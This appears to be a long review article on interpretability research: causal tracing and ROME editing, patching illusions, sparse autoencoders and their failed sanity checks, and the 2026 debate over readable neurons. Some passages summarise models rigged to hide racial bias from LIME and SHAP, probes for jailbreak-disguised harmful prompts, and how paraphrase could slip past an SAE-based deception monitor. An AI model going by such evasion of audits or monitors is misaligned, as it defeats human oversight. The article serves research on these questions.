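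On average, the effects were largest in the early layers, so Meng and colleagues edited facts there. Their method, ROME, rewrites the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. It worked very well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly. For each fact, it compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit, but ROME could still change them.

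ROME rarely fails, which leaves tracing little to predict. It achieved 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five different problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the choice of layer accounted for only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to predict, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial problem that copies its own set-up, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer to a noisy question. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose one.

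Hase and colleagues credit tracing with helping to show that the last word of the subject matters, and editing there does work better on average. But in their view, tracing measures where information travels through the network, while editing depends on where an intervention can override that information, much as somebody can tamper with a letter at any sorting office on its route. They tested only simple facts and no model larger than GPT-J. Barez and colleagues still include knowledge editing via localisation among the safety applications in their 2026 survey, but a successful edit no longer shows that researchers found where the model stores the fact.

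A related problem affects *subspace patching*, in which researchers overwrite the activations along one direction and check whether the output changes as expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that the patch can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They called this an illusion and argued that it helps explain Hase's result. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations, and that the examples resulted from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its patches. Both sides accept the method when other evidence supports it, but they disagree about how common the illusion is.

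LIME and SHAP, two popular tools from 2016 and 2017, explain a model's decision by varying the input and recording how the output changes. Many of the varied inputs look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but not on inputs that looked artificial, and the tools' explanations reflected the non-discriminatory behaviour. Both tools remain in wide use, and they can still help people who have no reason to suspect the model's developer of hiding something.

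### Too few examples

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for the language model BERT with several datasets. The top sentences from one dataset would suggest a clear concept for a neuron, but those from another would suggest a different one. Each dataset covers only part of what a model can represent, so a label needs testing on other datasets.

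Influence functions, which researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example had been absent. They worked well in small models, but Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates were often badly wrong in deeper networks. In 2023 Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic revived the method for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They estimated how a trained model would shift if an example counted for slightly more and the model had to stay close to its current state, and they no longer claimed to predict the result of retraining from scratch. This narrower claim is an honest correction because it can still be proved wrong.

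### The record in one table

The last two rows concern disputes that are still open.

| Claim | Date of claim | Correction | What fell | What survived | Check that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps show what a network relies on | From 2013 | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Visual appeal as evidence | Gradient maps and GradCAM as measures of sensitivity | Randomise weights and labels |
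| Class-selective neurons matter most | 2011–2017 | Morcos and colleagues, 2018 | Selectivity as a sign of importance | The existence of selective neurons | Silence them and compare with random neurons |
| Attention weights explain predictions | From 2015 | Jain and Wallace, 2019; reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019 | The heat map as the reason for an output | Attention as a noisy guide to importance | Try equal weights, then intervene |
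| An accurate probe shows what a network encodes | From 2015 | Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | Accuracy as sufficient evidence | Probes with high selectivity | Control tasks |
| LIME and SHAP reveal a model's reasons | 2016–2017 | Slack and colleagues, 2020 | Their use against a developer who hides bias | Their use on models nobody has rigged | Rigged models with a known bias |
| A neuron's top examples show its meaning | 2010s | Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021 | Labels from one dataset | Patterns within a dataset | Examples from several datasets |
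| Influence functions trace predictions to training data | 2017 | Basu and colleagues, 2020; revival by Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | Reliable forecasts of retraining in deep networks | Estimates of small shifts in a trained model | Compare estimates with actual training |
| Locating a fact shows where to edit it | 2022 | Hase and colleagues, 2023 | Tracing as a guide to the best layer | Editing, and tracing as a map of information flow | Compare fact by fact, across layers |
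| Patching a subspace finds the feature a model uses | 2023 | Makelov and colleagues, 2023; reply by Wu and colleagues, 2024 | A changed output as sufficient proof | Patching with supporting evidence | Look for dormant pathways |
| Sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses | 2023–2024 | Several groups, from 2025 | Readable features as sufficient evidence | Features as hypotheses to test | Random networks and simple baselines |
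| The cat-and-car neuron has no single meaning | 2020 | Cammarata, 2026 | The "polysemantic" label, if he is right | The observation that it responds to both | None yet |

Some of the methods and claims that survived are stronger evidence than others. Researchers were using gradient maps and linear probes before anyone ran the controls, and both could have failed, so nobody picked them with hindsight. Defending attention as only a plausible explanation looks more like a retreat, since most people who published attention heat maps had claimed more than that. The mistake that most clearly recurred was leaving out a control. Saliency researchers were comparing trained networks with random ones in 2018, and in 2025 the same comparison exposed problems with sparse autoencoders.

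## Sparse autoencoders from first results to failed controls

In October 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to extract readable features from a network's overlapping neurons. By 2026, researchers had found that several of the scores supporting this impression change surprisingly little when parts of the SAE, or of the network it describes, are random. Saliency maps and probes had already failed tests of this kind, so SAE developers could have known which controls to run.

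### Reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty

Given activations *x*, an SAE first computes *z* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), which contains one number for every entry in its dictionary. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂. Each entry therefore has a rule that determines when it is active and a direction that it contributes when it is. Training adjusts both to minimise, on average over many activations,

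‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the active entries' values multiplied by a constant λ, so every active entry increases the loss. Without this penalty, an SAE with a large dictionary could reconstruct the activations perfectly from a mix of meaningless entries.

In the earlier invented network with three neurons, a car produces the activations (1, 1, 0). Suppose the dictionary has three directions of length 1: "cat" (1, 0, 0), "rain" (0, 1, 0) and "car" (0.71, 0.71, 0). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly by giving "cat" and "rain" a value of 1 each, with a penalty of 2λ, or by giving "car" alone a value of 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours "car". Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a direct limit on activity. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the *k* entries with the highest scores.

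*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains why sparse autoencoders might undo superposition. Superposition requires features to be rarely active, so each activation should be the sum of a few feature directions. Searching for directions that allow such short sums may therefore recover the features. But a dictionary of directions can also rebuild activations from short sums without containing any direction the network uses. Mathematicians who study this kind of problem already knew that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary.

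### The claims of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) made SAEs popular. It applied the method to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary, it decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them far easier to interpret than the neurons.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a feature that responds to the word "God". The text that activated it most was a sentence from the ancient historian Josephus. When the feature was active, the model gave more probability to "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" as the next piece of text. The neuron that contributed most to the feature responded mainly to non-English text, so studying that neuron would not have revealed the feature.

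In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and other groups did the same for GPT-4 and Google's Gemma 2. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger dictionary had entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. This seemed to suggest that a large enough dictionary would list everything. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured something similar, that large enough SAEs might identify a set of "true features".

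Sparse autoencoders appealed to safety researchers because of a plan called enumerative safety, which depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. With such an account, a developer could look for dangerous computations and be confident of having found them all. A feature that represents a chemical element is a real finding, but it is very little evidence that a complete list of features exists.

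### No single list of features

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that entries split as the dictionary grows. An entry for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, became three entries, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. If larger dictionaries only divided old entries more finely, the splitting would be no more of a problem than having maps at different scales. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries do only this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

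Leask and colleagues added entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If an added entry improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of activations, it held information the smaller SAE had missed. If it made reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which was now counted twice. They tried this on eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for a version of Gemma 2. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of entry, so the smaller ones had missed some information entirely.

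They then trained SAEs on the directions of another SAE's entries, to see whether these would break into parts. An entry for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The sparsity penalty explains why such compounds arise. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe any coloured shape, but a blue square then takes two active entries. With nine entries, one for each combination, it takes only one. Training therefore rewards "blue square" for the same reason it rewarded "car" over "cat plus rain", whether or not the network has any such concept.

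These results are strong evidence against the existence of one complete list of basic features, at least one that SAEs of this design could find. Individual entries can still be useful, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task. That works for explaining one behaviour, but it doesn't help enumerative safety, because a list that changes with the chosen dictionary size can't show that nothing is missing.

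### Random networks

The next audit used the same kind of test on SAEs that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps in 2018. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also included a control in which every word received fresh random activations each time it appeared, so the SAEs had nothing consistent to find.

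To score an entry, one language model read texts that activated the entry and wrote a description of it. A model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that activated the entry. Heap and colleagues scored 100 entries from each SAE this way. For the largest model they studied, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance.

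Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had compared trained and random one-layer networks in 2023, and their scores separated the two well. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks when the models were small, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Anthropic had run the right control, but its result didn't carry over to larger models, where people most wanted to use the method.

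A random network may score well because language is sparse, in that most words are absent from most sentences. The network can pass this structure on without having learned anything. An SAE then finds dictionary entries for particular words, and these entries are easy to describe. In chess, where useful concepts need not be rare, Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs were much better at extracting structure from trained networks than from random ones.

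The forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, two researchers who work on SAEs, accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated scoring. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity spreads over different words, and their data partly support this explanation. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features, but in random networks the entries stayed tied to one or a few words. SAEs therefore find something in trained networks that is missing from random ones, but the standard readability score doesn't measure it.

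### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE rather than the language model. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE to recover the directions.

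All four captured about 71% of the variation in the activations (an explained variance of about 0.71). Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to recover them. Another type of SAE, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features on the same data with an explained variance of about 0.67. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

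Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training they had restricted. In one version, they fixed each entry's direction at random and trained only the rule for when the entry is active. In another, they trained the directions and fixed the rule at random, except for the activity threshold, which the SAE could still adjust. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 means a right angle.

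In the headline results, handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing with a single entry, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test swaps entries' values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. The results for BatchTopK on one layer of a Gemma 2 model show that the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different handicapped SAEs, so the figures are less damaging to ordinary SAEs than they look.

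| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activity rules fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Editing is much worse with truly random directions. The SAE that matches ordinary training on editing is only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows an angle of 37 degrees, so a direction can consist of 0.8 parts random starting point and 0.6 parts something learned (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so almost all of the learned part can point at the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any entry. This rules out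 a close match, but an entry could still point towards the feature enough to be useful.

Tightening the limit to 0.95 left about 0.31 parts for learning, yet editing fell only to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, so small adjustments can evidently achieve a lot. Across several layers, models and types of SAE, ordinary training still did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Nearly match, on some tests" would be a fairer summary than "match". Still, an SAE that has learned the network's own features should win easily, and ordinary training often wins by only a few hundredths.

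Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That scope is right, because the study shows that the usual scores don't prove an SAE has found real features, but it doesn't show that the features are unreal. One defence of SAEs is that entries are meaningful in groups even if single entries aren't. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with five entries at once, and the best handicapped SAEs trailed by only 3–8%. The defence also wouldn't justify the most popular uses of SAEs, in which researchers label a single entry or switch it on and off.

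### Losing to linear probes

A method can get a network's features wrong and still be useful, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on a practical task, training probes. They chose conditions in which they expected SAEs to help. If an SAE's dictionary entries correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and be more robust than one that uses raw activations.

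The researchers collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared two imagined practitioners, one who has only ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, and one who can also use SAE probes. For each task, both pick the method that does best on validation data and then apply it to new cases. With plenty of data, the second practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than the first.

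Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and in another test made one class rare. On average, access to SAE probes didn't help in either case. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did worse on average, both on mislabelled data and on test data that differed from the training data. A few of the entries behind the failures were clearly irrelevant; for example, one probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on an entry for scientific equipment.

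An earlier post about the project was more favourable. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the later results as "substantially more negative".

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task closer to safety, detecting whether a user wants to do harm. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks to get around a model's refusals). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources with other jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts were made to look dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contains.

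An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what DeepMind's team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

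The two studies are not two independent negative results. They share two authors, and both mainly used DeepMind's published SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 models with 9 billion parameters. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model, which reduces the overlap but does not remove it.

Marks raised a better objection in the discussion of DeepMind's post, arguing that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce better probes. The experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that could be false for harmful intent however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that he could have accepted SAE probes performing slightly worse, but that a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

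Marks is right that sparse probing doesn't directly test a decomposition, but his objection doesn't cover another of DeepMind's results. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, without restricting the number of entries, AUROC on the new prompts fell by 0.04–0.05 because the SAEs had discarded information about harmful intent. Marks accepted that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs in particular, and that people who had counted on enumerative safety should change their views a lot. He had never counted on it himself, because he thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already.

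### Checking the benchmarks

Most comparisons between SAEs use SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether its scores repeat when nothing has changed, rise as an SAE trains, and match the known answers on artificial data. He advises against using two of the six measures because they did badly.

One of these is spurious correlation removal. It starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for instance one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the entries linked to gender. At some settings, scores fell during SAE training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Scores fell in the same way on the other discredited test, which switches off the entries for one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for the other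 classes still work.

The remaining measures are usable but imprecise. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, each trained three times from different random starting points, only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between them. On several of the others, the top-scoring SAE changed with each round of training, so a researcher who ran the benchmark once would have published a result that depended on luck. This undermines many claims of small improvements in SAE design, but not comparisons between very different SAEs, where the measures gave broadly consistent results.

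Chanin's audit also affects how to read the study of random directions. For SAEBench's original single-entry probing test, Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of about 0.03 on this kind of test, though they averaged three runs, which reduces the noise. An insensitive test makes good and bad SAEs look alike, so the near-tie may be partly due to the test. The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit was a probing test built from the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, so a study unfavourable to SAEs gave the field its best way to tell whether they are improving.

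### What people use SAEs for in late 2026

Exploration is the best-supported use of SAEs. An SAE can suggest something that nobody thought to look for, and the researcher can then check it by other means. Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE entry for question marks separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They fixed the data, and said they might never have spotted the problem with linear probes alone. The linear probes in their comparison therefore benefited from data that an SAE had helped to clean.

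SAEs are useful for generating hypotheses, but nobody has shown that they are generally the best tool for it. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest. Marks mentions a language model auditing exercise in which semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was also a good baseline.

Marks sees more promise in removing an unwanted concept when no labelled data isolate it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They read the descriptions of the entries and switched off those related to gender, without using any examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that the method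 would work on harder ones, but he still argued that few other techniques could attempt to remove a concept without such labels.

Researchers also use SAE entries to steer models, by raising or lowering an entry's activity as the model writes. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*, reporting that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The question is therefore unsettled, and the early poor results may have had as much to do with how people used the SAEs as with the SAEs themselves.

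Detection is riskier, because a monitor has to work on wording nobody anticipated. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether active entries stayed active. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, common entries nearly always did. Rare entries, active on 0.5–5% of inputs, stayed active 65% of the time in a small SAE and 58.5% of the time in a larger one that also allowed more active entries.

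Most of the decline came from the higher limit on active entries, which also improved reconstruction. Rare entries tend to sit just above the cut-off, so a slight rewording can push them below it. Huang and colleagues changed the training to keep them above it, which raised the rate by about 9 percentage points on held-out texts. Some rare entries may track exact wording and should switch off when the wording changes. But if an entry for deception were as fragile as the average rare entry in the larger SAE, a monitor that relied on it would miss about four paraphrases in ten.

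## The claim that single neurons are readable after all

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because single neurons looked unreadable. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued that it was mostly a mistake. Parts of his case are strong. But the comparison that made it famous, 1.7% of neurons understood in 2023 versus about 90% in 2026, relies on two very different measurements. By late November, nobody outside his company appeared to have repeated the 2026 measurement.

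### How neurons came to look unreadable

The 2020 paper that introduced the cat-and-car neuron was mostly optimistic. Olah and colleagues wrote that the neurons of InceptionV1, the image-recognition network they studied, seemed understandable, including some that had looked inscrutable at first. But people remembered exceptions such as this one. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, wrote that "as far as anyone can tell" cats and cars share no feature that would explain the neuron, which just happened to end up responding to both.

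The paper also showed a circuit in which a neuron for cars seemed to feed into neurons for dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it, and they used this example to introduce superposition.

Two projects in 2023 seemed to confirm the problem in language models. Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. At OpenAI, Cammarata started a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The same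 post concludes that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic models had found polysemantic ones, so the evidence was not limited to the example of cats and cars.

### The argument of 2026

Cammarata begins *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* with the old examples, a grid of cat and car pictures that activate the same neuron. He had seen the grid hundreds of times before he asked what the pictures might all have in common, and then he saw the V shape almost at once. Hindustan Times reports that pool tables also activate the neuron, but a dobermann's face or a snail's shell doesn't. This is the right kind of evidence because it tests the V-shape explanation on pictures that contain neither a cat nor a car. A tougher test would use round-faced cats and pointed objects picked by someone who hadn't seen how the neuron responds.

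He rejects the car-and-dog circuit for a different reason. If the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons, something in a later layer should read that combination back out, and he found nothing that does. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he saw, and that he knows of no other published example. If so, the first real-world support for a hypothesis that shaped years of research was one misread example.

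Cammarata's alternative to superposition is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might call it an arbitrary mixture. In another case, which thezvi quotes, a neuron fired on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" again.

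A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so recursive generalization could become an excuse for any odd mix of meanings in a neuron. Somebody determined to link cats with cars could also point out that both sit in driveways. But the idea can be tested, because it concerns the order in which a neuron acquires its meanings, and researchers can watch that happen. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and reports that they expanded to reasonably related concepts. Under superposition, the choice of which concepts share a neuron should be close to arbitrary, so somebody who sees only an early version of a neuron should be unable to guess its later additions. If Cammarata is right, they should often succeed.

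Cammarata's strongest evidence is an experiment on the whole network. Superposition is supposed to happen because a network runs out of neurons. He kept the size of InceptionV1 and its training data the same but adopted architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the original network, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. In the new one, he counts 99–100% of them as easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, changing the architecture without adding neurons shouldn't have fixed it.

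He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, the small networks should have had more neurons that mix unrelated things. The result still depends largely on who decides what is "easily interpretable", and an image network from 2014 is very different from a current language model.

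The essay reports preliminary audits of language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, he estimates that about 70% have one main meaning.

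### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines a neuron pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron in a language model's feed-forward layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running total, multiplied by its activation. In models such as Qwen3, that activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so one neuron can push in two opposite directions.

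Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on court rulings and strongly negative on recipes. Each pole responds to one topic, so an audit that scores poles separately would record two successes. An audit of whole neurons might record one failure, because the neuron responds to two unrelated topics. Scoring the poles separately is reasonable, since the model can respond differently to positive and negative values, but it raises the success rate. If 90% of poles pass and the passing poles are spread at random, both poles pass in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9).

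| Result | Model | What researchers counted | What it took to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half the variance in activation |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

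The standard for passing matters more than the choice between neurons and poles. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the Titanic, which also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among 1,000 words its activation is 10 on five words about the Titanic, 2 on 200 words about other ships and engines, and 0 on the rest. The explanation "the Titanic" predicts 10 for the first five words and 0 for all others, so its squared errors add up to 200 × 2² = 800. The squared deviations of the activations from their average of 0.45 add up to 1,097.5. The explanation accounts for 1 − 800/1,097.5, or about 27%, of the variance, and the neuron fails by the standard of 2023. It passes easily by the standard of 2026, because it responds mainly to one subject and weakly to related ones.

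The 70% figure at least concerns the same model as the 1.7%, and with a random sample of 500, its margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Some of the improvement is probably real, since GPT-4 was a much weaker explainer than the tools of 2026, and a bad explanation can make a readable neuron look unreadable. To find out how much, someone would have to score the new explanations of those 500 neurons by the old threshold.

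Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He had removed the figure from a draft, but restored a rough one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. That was an understandable mistake, because a number he himself calls a "broad pointer" became the headline.

### The reception

OpenAI employees were the most enthusiastic. Dean Ball suggested the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. thezvi thinks the work is important but oversold, and quotes an observer who noticed that the people celebrating were mostly outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a friendly response, warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what they imply.

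Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is hard to settle because it depends on what counts as one meaning. In the Titanic neuron, Cammarata sees one subject and closely related ideas, while a stricter reader could see a shipwreck, a category of travel and a type of machine.

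Nanda's other worry, about dangerous combinations of harmless-looking neurons, would remain even if everybody accepted the 90% figure. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report, Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internals that researchers understand at below 0.01%. He and Cammarata can both be right, because someone can know the main job of nearly every neuron and still have almost no idea how thousands of them together produce an answer, just as a list of employees' job titles doesn't explain a company's decision. Chris Potts of Stanford University said, more harshly, that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. That is a fair criticism of the audits of language models but not of the work on retrained image networks.

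Cammarata originally wrote "it's not a cat and car neuron", but revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The change is small, but under the new wording both descriptions are true of the same neuron, so whether it is polysemantic depends partly on the level of description.

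### The technical paper and the first outside checks

The promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, 26 days after the essay. Its five authors, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each word to a few of its many subnetworks. They asked whether a few neurons account for most of the model's computation at any moment, whether each neuron has few roles, and whether a short description can predict what it does.

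To answer the first question, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen subnetworks and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter little on average, which supports Cammarata's decision to judge the Titanic neuron mainly by its strong ones. But an average over ordinary text could hide a large effect on rare inputs, which safety researchers worry about most.

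For the second, they traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some had more, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions, a version of the control that SAE researchers had too often left until later.

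The test of descriptions comes closest to allowing a fair comparison with 2023. A language model given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the alternative was random text, which makes the task fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to maritime law, the description "something legal" would probably do well too. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated, word by word, from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. That is a good result on a demanding measure, but it can't be compared with either the 1.7% or the 90%.

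The paper's conclusion is narrower than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few purposes, which a short description can capture. They write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and that they don't claim every neuron means one thing.

inneratom-ai checked the sparsity result on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, since Goodfire had measured it in only one. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model must keep per word. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has far more neurons. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, though in one of them by only 40%.

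This is bad news for anyone who hoped to follow a large model's reasoning neuron by neuron. The study also found that Goodfire's method had left one always-active subnetwork untouched. When inneratom-ai ranked all active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them instead of 7.8%. Still, the title "LLMs are not already clean" is stronger than these measurements justify, because they only show how many neurons a model needs. A model could need 286,000 neurons and each could still be perfectly readable. At the end of November, inneratom-ai had announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly but had not published it.

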